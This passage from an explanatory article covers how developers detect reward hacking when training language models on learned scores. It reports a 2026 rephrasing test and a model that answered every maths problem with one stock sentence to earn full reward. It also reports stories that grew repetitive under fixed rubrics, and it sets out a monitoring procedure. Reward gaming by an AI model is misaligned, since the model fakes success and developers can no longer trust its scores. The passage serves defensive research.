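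Developers can look for exploits directly by reading the highest-scoring outputs, because training makes these outputs more common. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rewrites use a trick that earns the highest reward. A random sample of 50 rewrites would include at least one of the 20 about 64% of the time, while the 50 with the highest reward would include all of them. But reading only the highest-scoring rewrites can miss errors that don't change the reward, so the developer also needs to read a random sample, with the source text beside each rewrite.

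### The rephrasing test

In *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues presented a way to estimate how much of a gain in reward depends on wording. They worked with process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on AIME problems, with scores from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the only reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

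They then reworded the trained model's solutions to problems it had not seen in training, without changing the mathematics. If the model had learned to reason better, the scores should have stayed about the same.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.246 |
| Trained model | 0.641 |
| Trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

The share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx43\%$$

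Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since almost all the answers were still wrong. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained model's solutions as elaborate but flawed, and such arguments can keep their structure when the words change. The 43% is uncertain because they reworded only the trained model's solutions. If rewording also lowers the score of the untrained model's solutions, some of the drop isn't due to training.

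Rewording ordinary solutions had changed the average score by only −0.02 for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer and −0.01 for a Qwen scorer, which suggested that wording had little effect on scorers of this kind. The smaller Skywork scorer used in training may have been more sensitive, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a developer should run the rewording test on the trained model's outputs as well as on ordinary text.

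When Tiwari and colleagues trained on the Qwen scorer instead, the model learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence earned a reward of 1.0 because it contains no mathematical error, but accuracy fell to zero. Anyone who read a few outputs would have noticed that the model had stopped solving the problems.

Tiwari and colleagues tested only mathematics. The test needs a change to work for rewriting, because careless rewording can make a formal text less formal, which should lower its style score. A developer could have another model replace the stock phrases with equally formal alternatives, ask people to confirm that the formality and the facts are unchanged, and then score the results again. A large drop in the style score would suggest that the classifier had been rewarding particular phrases. Rewording the untrained model's outputs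 in the same way would provide a baseline.

### Signs of over-optimisation in stories

Like rewriting, story writing has no answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, with a language model scoring each story against a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose steadily towards its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model soon stopped improving.

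Their own method changes the reward during training by adding a new criterion every 100 steps and giving it half the total weight. A judge compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. The table compares the two approaches. Entropy measures how varied the model's word choices are, and the win rates come from GPT-5.2.

| Model | Repetition score | Entropy compared with the start | Win rate against untrained model |
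|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.51 | – | – |
| Fixed criteria | 13.58 | 0.73 | 57.5% |
| Changing criteria | 7.52 | 0.93 | 73.9% |

With fixed criteria, the repetition score rose by 18%, and stray non-English tokens appeared in some stories. In one story, a run of underscores and symbols interrupted the opening sentence. Motwani and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A reader would immediately notice such a fault, which an average quality score could easily hide.

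The fixed-criteria model still beat the untrained one, so these signs accompanied a stall in quality rather than a collapse. In a separate experiment, Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

Professional annotators preferred the changing-criteria model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. They did not compare the changing-criteria model with the fixed-criteria model, so the evidence that those two differ comes from language models' judgments. The result also depended on how the stories were judged. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the changing-criteria model's stories to the untrained model's in 59.2% of comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score (40.0 against 40.8).

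### A monitoring procedure

A developer could combine these checks as follows for a model trained on style, similarity and fluency rewards. The numbers of texts and steps are suggestions.

1. **Before training, set aside 500 source texts and choose the held-out measures.** These should include a style model with different training data and a large language model that sees the source. Test them on rewrites with deliberate errors as well as on ordinary ones. Pauli and colleagues showed that such examples expose weak metrics, though they did not monitor a training run.
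2. **Save a copy of the model every 100 steps and score its rewrites one by one.** Report the share that pass on style, similarity and fluency together. Krishna and colleagues tested per-output scoring on finished rewriting systems. The interval is a guess based on how quickly quality peaked in the story experiment.
3. **Track length, repeated word pairs, common openings, identical outputs and entropy.** Repetition and falling entropy accompanied reward hacking in story writing, but Motwani and colleagues did not test a level at which to stop.
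4. **Check names, numbers and dates with a program, and ask the judge about other changes of meaning.** Large judges have done well on finished rewrites. Their accuracy on the outputs of a model trained against these three scores is unknown.
5. **Read the 50 rewrites with the highest reward and 50 chosen at random.** Researchers have found many exploits by reading outputs, but the studies described here don't measure how often this method succeeds.
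6. **If the reward rises over two checks while the held-out measures stay flat or fall, pause training and run the rephrasing test.** The evidence for this test comes from one training run in mathematics, and the version for formal text is untested.
7. **Ask people to compare the best two or three copies without knowing which is which.** Human comparison is well established, although 200 comparisons will reveal only fairly large differences.

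The people in the last step should not have helped to choose the finalists. Picking the best of 20 saved copies by one judge's scores is a small best-of-n selection, so the winner's score will tend to be too high. A separate human comparison avoids grading the winner with the same measure that selected it.
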